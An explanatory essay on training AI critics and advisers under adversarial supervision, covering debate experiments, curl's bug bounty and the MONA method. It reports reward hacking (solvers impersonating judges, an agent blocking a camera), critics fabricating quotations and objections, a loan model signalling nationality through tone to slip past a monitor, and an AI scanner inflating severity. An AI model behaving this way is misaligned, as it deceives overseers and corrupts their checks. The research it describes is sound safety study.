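In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using an opposing critic to train systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. They argued that exposing a lie should be easier than defending one, because an adviser with a false conclusion has to defend every step that supports it, while the critic only needs to find one step that fails. Suppose the adviser claims that a product will break even within a year. The critic replies that this depends on the cost per unit, the adviser defends its figure, and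 the critic points out that the figure leaves out shipping. A judge who couldn't audit the whole plan can still look up the shipping charge. If false claims usually lose in this way, an adviser rewarded for winning should learn to make true ones.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) summarizes the formal version. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes problems far too long for the judge to work through alone. The paper also describes the best-known objection, obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split its case into parts so that the error is in a part nobody can refute in practice. For example, it could make a simple claim about arithmetic depend on whether some enormous number is prime.

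Theorists responded with a version that requires the opponent to state a probability for every part of the argument. Guan and Hou trained a pair of 1-billion-parameter models to play it on reading-comprehension questions. The models exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Models this small may just be bad at the game, since even before training they sometimes failed to give a valid probability. But a proof about perfect players doesn't guarantee that training will produce players close to perfect.

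### Why two partisans can find more than one neutral investigator

Economists have a separate argument for hiring opponents, which is about effort rather than lying. Dewatripont and Tirole made it in *Advocates* (1999), and Beniers, Dur and Swank restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003).

Suppose a company can expand a product, cut it back or leave it alone. It makes a change if it sees evidence for only that change, and leaves the product alone if it sees evidence for both changes or neither. The company can't write an enforceable contract about the quality of evidence, so it has to tie advisers' pay to its own decision.

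Now suppose it hires one investigator, who gets a bonus whenever the company makes a change. Each search, for expansion or for cutting back, has a probability *x* of finding evidence. Searching on one side produces a change with probability *x*. Searching on both sides produces one with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because two findings cancel out. The second search therefore raises the chance of a bonus by only

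$$2x(1-x) - x = x(1-2x)$$

If *x* is 40%, that is 8 percentage points. If each search takes $1,000 worth of effort, the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make the second search worthwhile. At that minimum, the investigator expects to receive $6,000 for $2,000 of work. If *x* is 50% or more, no bonus is large enough, because the second search is at least as likely to destroy a case as to create one.

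Using two advocates avoids the problem. One gets a bonus only if the company expands, and the other only if it cuts back. If both search, each one's chance of winning the bonus is *x*(1 − *x*), or 24%, so a bonus of about $4,170 covers the cost of searching. The company expects to pay $2,000 in total for the same two searches.

Beniers and colleagues add that it can help to let one side go first. When both sides search over a longer period and one finds evidence early, the other may give up. If the advocate for expansion presents its evidence first, the company can then offer the opponent a bonus for preventing the expansion. An AI critic that reads a finished proposal is in the opponent's position.

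The model assumes that advocates can't forge or conceal evidence. In Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, parties can distort evidence at a cost, and they do so when they testify. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) found that a single adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker has more reason to look for information but reveals less of it. A language model can invent a plausible flaw with almost no effort, so the economic case for advocates carries over to AI only if the judge can recognize invented flaws.

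### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first evidence that training models to debate makes judges more accurate, but its debaters had to defend assigned answers. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) let the model choose its own answer. It studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model replaces the human rater.

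1. The solver reads a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight separate times on whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward, *r*, is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

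One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge came to supervise a model more accurate than itself. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one run that rewarded the solver for correct answers to show what was achievable.

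| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

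The critic made a more important difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add commentary impersonating the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

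Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

$$\text{MCC}=(a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here *a* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among all answers, *p* is the share that are correct and *q* is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.74. If the solver becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 68 correct and 24 wrong answers, the solver's average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.92, but the MCC drops to 0.29. In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

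Part of that delay could come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Still, two simpler remedies failed. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, the solver learned to fool it faster than in the ordinary runs without a critic. Making the solver write short, numbered steps also gave worse results.

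### Why the critiques had to be short

In the debate runs, critiques could be at most 50, 100 or 150 words long. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post accompanying the paper, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

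A simple formula shows why a critic that always wins is useless for training. Suppose the solver is right with probability *p*, and the judge accepts a share *a* of correct answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. The solver's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = b + p\,(a-b)$$

When a solver becomes more accurate, its expected reward rises in proportion to *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and *b* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a solver that raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points gains 0.07 in expected reward. A solver that learns to fool the judge shrinks this gain by raising *b*. A critic that can talk the judge out of accepting any answer also shrinks it, by pushing both *a* and *b* towards zero. If the judge accepts only 2% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the same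 improvement in accuracy raises the expected reward by 0.002.

The critic also has an advantage because it replies to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. Word limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic was already using bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The solver's accuracy remained stable. A drawback of the limit is that a subtle flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

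The researchers told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward favored disagreement. If all eight votes would go to a correct solution, the critic gets no reward for agreeing with it, but gets 0.125 for a quibble that changes one vote. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

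Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this because they plan to discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney. It may argue a bad case as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. A company that uses only the trained adviser could accept this too, but if its managers also read the critic's objections, those objections need to be true.

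The researchers also tested whether a critic would do better with a reward based on the true answers. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, in two ways. When they rewarded the critic for correctly declaring whether a solution was right, it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for the judge reaching the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognize errors that it struggled to make the judge see. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely have changed its mind.

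### Better answers from an unfair critic

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of another 2026 project, in which the critic did fool the judge. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to play both solver and critic on difficult problems from a standard mathematics dataset. The main judge was a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the longest version of the game, the solver proposed a solution, the critic replied, the solver answered the criticism, and the critic responded once more.

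After about 50 training steps, the judge began rejecting correct solutions more and more often. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. With a stronger judge, the same trend appeared later.

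The solver's accuracy rose throughout. With the weaker judge, it ended up between that of a solver trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. A likely explanation, based on the formula, is that training still strongly favors correct answers even if the judge accepts only 30% of them, as long as it accepts far fewer wrong ones. However, these results are preliminary and come from a single random seed, and with the stronger judge the training methods were hard to tell apart.

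The team blamed the game's rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection but not for honesty, and let it speak last. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They didn't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

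Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems also mattered. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues believe this is why the team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's problems were harder, so its model had more mathematics to learn. DeepMind also set word limits, which gave the critic less room for rhetoric.

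### When a weak judge gains from a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts without training any of the models. The critic could agree with the answer or reject it. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems. The table shows macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect score.

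| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its author's defense | Answer and critique | Full debate with rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
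| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues mainly compare full debate with a version in which the author alone defends the answer. In some rows, this comparison makes debate look more helpful than it is. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 with a one-sided defense, and 0.746 with a debate, so the critic did little more than reverse the drop caused by the author's defense. Debate clearly improved on the answer alone only in the two logic rows and in the two rows for the larger Qwen pair.

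They concluded from the code and logic results that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it. On code, the smaller gpt-oss judge often failed to check. It did some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis but not an established rule, because the analysis covered only five pairs of models.

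Even a judge that benefits from a critic can trust it too much. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often simply accepts the critic's view. The debater and judge also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

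One reader of the update objected that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the method amounts to giving a grader more help. The critic's freedom to agree makes these results a poor guide to what a critic will do once training rewards it for winning. They are more relevant to a company that wants a second opinion on a finished plan.

Rebuttals added almost nothing in these tests. In the pairs that benefited from a critic in the original study, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. DeepMind also found no advantage in letting the solver reply to the critic when it used its normal judge. The reply did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge without it. In the debates, however,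 the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated the effects of training instead of training a model, which took less compute. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model act as judge and score the results. It then favored the solutions that scored best, as training would. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

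In Arcadia's experiments, selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference over using ordinary ones. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions, and choosing among existing answers can't produce the tricks that a solver would gradually develop while training on thousands of problems. An ordinary critic may therefore be enough for picking the best of several plans but not for protecting a judge from such tricks during a long training run.

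### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes an experiment in which people discussed compensation for an injured person. Each participant believed that three others were taking part by computer, but the researchers had written all the messages in advance. The participants favored low compensation. Some then faced a dissenter who favored a high amount, while others faced someone who made the same arguments as a devil's advocate, at the experimenter's request.

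Participants who faced the sincere dissenter afterwards listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view. The assigned opponent seems to have helped them convince themselves they were right.

One possible explanation is that people dismissed the devil's advocate as insincere. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, using a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position and one known to believe it. The arguments were again identical. Participants proposed more and better solutions after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to believe the position,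 so being asked to play the role was enough to remove the benefit.

Devil's advocates may still be better than no opposition. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, who compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) made a similar comparison and found that real differences of opinion did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their view. Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so they don't show how much either kind of opposition improves final decisions.

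Serious preparation may bring a devil's advocate closer to a real dissenter. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment company that spends several days writing a case against each stock it has decided to buy and then defends that case under questioning. She considers this close to real dissent, but it is one company's practice, not an experiment.

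A critic rewarded for every rejection resembles an appointed devil's advocate, and its decision to object carries no information. Suppose 30% of a company's launch plans are bad. If the critic objects to every plan, the chance that a plan is bad is still 30% after an objection. If it objects to 90% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, an objection raises that chance to 66%, and silence lowers it to 5%. Elasky and colleagues' critic could provide this kind of signal because it was free to agree. The company can still learn from a critic that always objects, but only by examining what it says.

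### Winning the argument or confirming the flaw

The verdict in a debate depends on what the critic can make the judge believe. If the critic claims that the revenue forecast counts an order twice, it can win by convincing the judge, even if the forecast is correct. It can also lose after finding a real error, as DeepMind's critic often must have done when it was rewarded for leading the judge to the truth. A validator that recalculates the forecast gives the same result however well the critic argues. With a validator, the critic can also lose money for a false allegation, as in the penalty formula for confirmed flaws, whereas in DeepMind's debate a failed objection earned no less than agreement.

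The company can combine the two methods by checking facts before the judge reads the arguments. A text search would have caught the quotations that DeepMind's critic invented, much as the validator in RLAC catches claims that the author never made. The company could remove such claims from the debate and penalize the critic for them. A longer word limit might then be safer, because the critic would have fewer ways to bluff in the extra space. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

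Even then, the judge has to decide questions that no check can settle, such as whether a competitor will cut its price. If the critic wins that argument, the company should record the price cut as a risk the judge found convincing, not as a confirmed flaw in the plan.

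## What did a software bug bounty show about invented and inflated flaws?

Confirming a flaw takes time. In training runs a program usually does it, but in a software bug bounty the software's developers do. Anyone can report a flaw, and the sender gets paid if the developers confirm it. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, has published detailed figures on how this worked out once AI made reports easy to write.

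curl's bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and ended on 31 January 2026. In that time, as Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. A low-severity vulnerability earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*.

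### From seven checks per flaw to more than twenty

In the bounty's first five and a half years, curl received 477 reports, and 73 of them (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities. The developers checked about seven reports for each one they confirmed. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%, so they checked more than 20 for each one.

In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. At the low end of that estimate, the team spent about 10 person-hours checking reports for each real vulnerability at the old rate, and over 30 at the new one. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. The estimate is rough, because the developers could dismiss the worst reports in minutes. Long, well-argued reports of nonexistent flaws took much more time, and AI had made those easy to produce.

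A 5% chance of $500 was worth $25 to the sender, who lost almost nothing if the report was rejected. The sender was in nearly the same position as a critic that is not penalized for false alarms. According to curl's new policy, which TechRadar quotes in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

Obvious AI fabrications, or "slop", made up only about 20% of submissions in the first half of 2025. Removing them would have raised a 5% confirmation rate to just over 6%. Most of the worthless reports looked human-written, though Stenberg suspected AI had misled many of their senders too. He also thought researchers might already have found the easy vulnerabilities.

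### After the money stopped

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Fewer reports arrived, but Stenberg wrote in his email newsletter, *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026), that some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub also lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the reward money was still gone.

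Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the share of reports confirmed had recovered to 15–16% by April. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI. In late May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that more than one report was arriving per day.

The developers again checked about seven reports for each real vulnerability, but they received far more reports. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and *Daniel's week* (5 June 2026) describes how this kept him from reviewing other changes to curl. The developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with nine published in all of 2025. A better critic can therefore give developers more work in total even while wasting less of their time per flaw.

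### Real bugs with the wrong label

A report can be wrong because the sender invented the flaw or because they exaggerated a real one, for example by calling an ordinary bug a vulnerability. Stenberg says that invented flaws have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but exaggerated ones have not.

In November 2026, Anthropic sent curl the results of OSS Scanner, its service for finding security flaws in important open-source software. The batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, along with 23 bugs that Anthropic had itself classed as ordinary. The developers' verdicts on the 45, as Stenberg gives them in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, were:

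| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports identified something that needed fixing, which gives the scanner a precision of 91% for faults of any kind. Its precision for vulnerabilities was 11%. A developer who rewarded the scanner for any confirmed fault would consider it excellent, even though the people reading its reports had to downgrade eight out of ten.

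Ordinary bugs made up 19.4% of reports in the bounty's first years and about 43% earlier in 2026. Some of the increase to 80% in this batch occurred because curl raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. The developers now reject more problems that arise only from unlikely combinations of settings. The 11% confirmed share in November is therefore not directly comparable with the 15–16% in April.

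The scanner is still worth taking seriously. In September, an Anthropic employee had used it to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, a memory error that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

Severity is partly a matter of opinion. Even before the flood of AI reports, researchers usually rated their findings several degrees higher than the curl team did, and agreeing on a rating could take a lot of argument. The team can also change its own verdicts. *Daniel's week* (18 April 2026) reports that Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability one Friday afternoon and then decided it was just a bug.

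### How much of this was about money?

Money seems to have mattered, since the number of reports fell as soon as the bounty ended. In December 2025, while the bounty was still running, Stenberg noted in the blog post *My first 20,000 curl commits* that the slop on HackerOne had not spread to curl's public bug reports and proposed code changes, which earned no bounty. But these channels differ from HackerOne in other ways too. Proposed changes, for instance, have to pass about 200 automated checks before a person needs to look at them.

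Payment alone, however, was evidently not enough to cause a flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, and their report volumes stayed flat or fell slightly in the year that curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that payment was a big part of the explanation but doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

Better AI tools are a strong rival explanation for the recovery. When someone asked on social media what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He also asked whether other open-source projects were getting more and better reports, and people from more than twenty said yes. One was Ruby, which was still paying bounties when curl stopped. The poll was informal, but a change in curl's payments would not easily explain an improvement across so many projects.

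Exaggeration is even harder to blame on the bounty. It continued for months after payment ended, and Anthropic stood to gain no reward from curl for its 45 reports. Unpaid reporters can still want public credit for finding a vulnerability, and some sincerely believe they are helping. A scanner built to find vulnerabilities may also tend to label whatever it finds as one.

The bounty probably encouraged invented reports, but curl's experience can't show by how much, because curl stopped paying and changed its reporting site on the same day, just before the tools improved. A fairer test would stop payments at some randomly chosen projects and continue them at others during the same months.

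### What the remedies cost

Many projects ask for a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the alleged flaw. Stenberg recommends including one because it helps prove that the problem is real and developers need it to test their fix. Writing one used to be hard work, but it now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a reproducer is a good way to keep out invented flaws, but it does little to prevent exaggeration. Anthropic's 45 findings came with reproducers, and 40 of them still weren't vulnerabilities. A reproducer shows that the program does something odd, but the behaviour may be harmless or even documented.

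People often suggested that curl charge for submitting a report and refund the money if the report was good. Stenberg agreed that this would probably slow the flood but refused for several reasons:

- Taking payments from many countries is complicated, and refunds and disputed charges create more work.
- A fee would keep some people from reporting, including some with real vulnerabilities.
- It seemed hostile for a project that wants to be as open as possible.
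- Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting such payments.

He left open the possibility that curl might need a fee later. A deposit works like the penalty for a rejected flaw. With a $500 reward and a $50 deposit, a report is worth sending only if its chance of success is above 50/550, or about 9%. Without a bounty, a sender can at most get the deposit back, so even a well-meaning sender with a 15% chance of being right would expect to lose $42.50.

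curl would also have to decide which reports deserve a refund. If it refunded only confirmed vulnerabilities, Anthropic would have lost 40 of its 45 deposits, 36 of them for pointing out real bugs. If it refunded every real bug, Anthropic would have lost only four, and exaggeration would have cost nothing.

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as not applicable. That matters to established users, but a newcomer can open another account, which is also why bans fail. The penalty also creates work, because some reporters argue for a different kind of rejection that doesn't affect their reputation. A company training a single AI critic has an advantage because the critic can't lose its record by opening a new account.

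Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share the work. However, attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Critics worried that researchers would underestimate serious vulnerabilities and post them publicly. Stenberg considers this risk low because it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

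The most drastic remedy was to stop accepting reports for all of July 2026. The developers felt immediate relief and returned to neglected work. When they reopened, they knew of no serious attack resulting from the pause, though Stenberg acknowledged it was too early to be sure.

### Paying for mistakes in scientific papers

Bounties can also work by invitation. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays selected experts to check influential scientific papers, mostly in psychology. They look for errors in the code, statistics and citations, according to Dementia Researcher's *cash for catching scientific errors*. The programme pays more for more severe errors, much as curl does, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page.

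Malte Elson, who runs the programme, writes in *The ERROR project*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that authors also receive bonuses, even when the reviewer finds minor errors in their papers. They have to agree to the review and supply their data and code. Authors who expect trouble can refuse, so the programme may underestimate how common serious errors are.

By July 2025, about 17 months after it started, ERROR had published four complete reviews. Elson had planned about 100 in four years, or roughly one every two weeks. One of the four found a major error that affected a core conclusion, the kind of error the programme was meant to find, but four papers are far too few to estimate an error rate.

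One of Gelman's readers asked whether an author could plant a mistake, tip off a friend and split the payment. One of the programme's leaders replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the reviewer. Elson added that the paper would first have to become influential, which makes the scheme a poor way to earn a few thousand Swiss francs.

ERROR avoids a flood of reports because it decides how many checks to buy, whereas curl had to read whatever arrived. That control makes ERROR slower, and AI is making its slowness more obvious. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems detect errors in policy research. The best recall rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months, in tests with one error per paper, and the cost of 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year. If ERROR accepted reports from anyone, it might soon be flooded as curl was.

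For decades, the computer scientist Donald Knuth has paid at least $2.56 to the first person who reports a new error in one of his books. In November 2026, according to CafeF's *AI khiến huyền thoại lập trình phải kêu cứu* (2026), he stopped considering new reports because readers using AI were sending more than he could check. Spot checks showed that most of the recent ones repeated errors that others had already reported, and even a correct duplicate can take up his time without improving the book.

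### Training a critic that respects the checker's time

When a company trains a critic on its launch plans, confirming each reported flaw takes time that could go to checking another report. Once reports queue up, the company pays the checker's wages and may also take longer to find a more important flaw waiting in the queue.

Suppose a team can check only seven reports a week and receives a batch like Anthropic's, with five vulnerabilities among 45 claims. If it picks seven at random, it can expect to find 0.8 of them. If the critic has put the most serious first, the team can find all five. Anthropic rated one finding medium and the other 44 low, so curl could barely use the severity labels to sort them.

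The company could let the critic submit only seven reports and base its reward on the severity that the checkers assign, after removing duplicates. It could also reduce the reward for every minute spent checking, even when a report is correct. That would discourage the overlong AI-written reports that Stenberg complains about, and the long arguments that critics learn to make when their reward depends on persuasion.

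Exaggeration could be discouraged by having the critic state the probability that the checkers will call a bug a vulnerability, then scoring that forecast. Under the Brier score, the average penalty would have been 0.89 if the critic had claimed certainty for all 45 findings, and 0.10 if it had said 11% for each. Identifying the five real vulnerabilities would have scored better still. However, this trains the critic to predict the developers' opinion, which can change within an afternoon.

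## Can rewarding outcomes be riskier than rewarding approval?

An adviser rewarded for results has less reason to flatter the principal, but it has a reason to get those results by any means it can find. Suppose a company rewards its adviser for the launch's profit. Over several months, the adviser recommends contract terms that look ordinary one by one but together make it almost impossible for customers to cancel. Profit rises, and training reinforces the whole plan, even though nobody at the company understood it or would have wanted it. If the company had instead rewarded each recommendation for how useful it looked at the time, the adviser would have had no reason to prefer these terms to other ordinary-looking ones.

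### Judging the steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for process supervision over outcome supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. Developers using outcome supervision adjust a whole system until its final results improve. With process supervision, they instead divide a task into steps that people understand and judge each step on its merits. Likewise, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

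One of the post's examples is an AI that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser would learn from the returns on product launches, trades and hires. A process-based one would learn to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools before the results are known. A compromise would use predicted long-term results to choose among decisions that look about equally good to the supervisor.

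The argument for process supervision is partly practical, because it still works when the outcome is decades away, and partly about safety. Any measure of success is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system will raise the measure by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than succeeding. Ought concedes that outcome training has usually won in the past, because adjusting every part of a system to improve one measure nearly always improves that measure. A reader replied that companies running process-based systems would face strong pressure to adjust them this way too. In another comment on Ought's post, a reader suggested using limited human supervision to specify the outcome better.

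In this argument, approval comes from a supervisor with time, tools and no stake in the answer. Approval from a principal who hopes the answer is 80% and clicks a thumbs-up is much worse, so the case for process supervision doesn't justify rewarding ordinary approval.

### Forecasting a step's value instead of observing it

Google DeepMind researchers turned the idea into a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim it at multi-step reward hacking, where at least two steps have to work together to earn the undeserved reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the step *i* that maximises its reward now plus its later rewards. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's forecast, *A*, of how much the step will help:

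$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + A_i$$

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. The overseer must make the forecast without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose the adviser helps define a "sale" in January and gets a reward of 1 in June if the launch meets its sales target. A loose definition raises the chance of that reward from 40% to 70%, so under ordinary training it increases the adviser's expected reward by 0.3, ignoring γ. With MONA, the adviser is rewarded for the definition in January, and a loose one gets a higher reward only if the overseer thinks it is more useful. The adviser may know that a loose definition would help it in June, but training doesn't reward it for acting on that knowledge.

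Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that it hadn't written. Both methods calculated rewards the same way and differed only in whether the reward for the program also influenced how the model wrote its tests.

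In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions.

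The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from DeepMind's released results that the ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The agent trained with MONA cheated in 0% and played as intended in 99.9%.

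### How much of the outcome can approval contain?

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the job itself and approves steps that would help.
2. It predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.
3. It asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market.
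4. It finishes the job itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
5. It lets the agent finish in a simulator and judges the consequences.
6. It lets the agent finish in reality and uses the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

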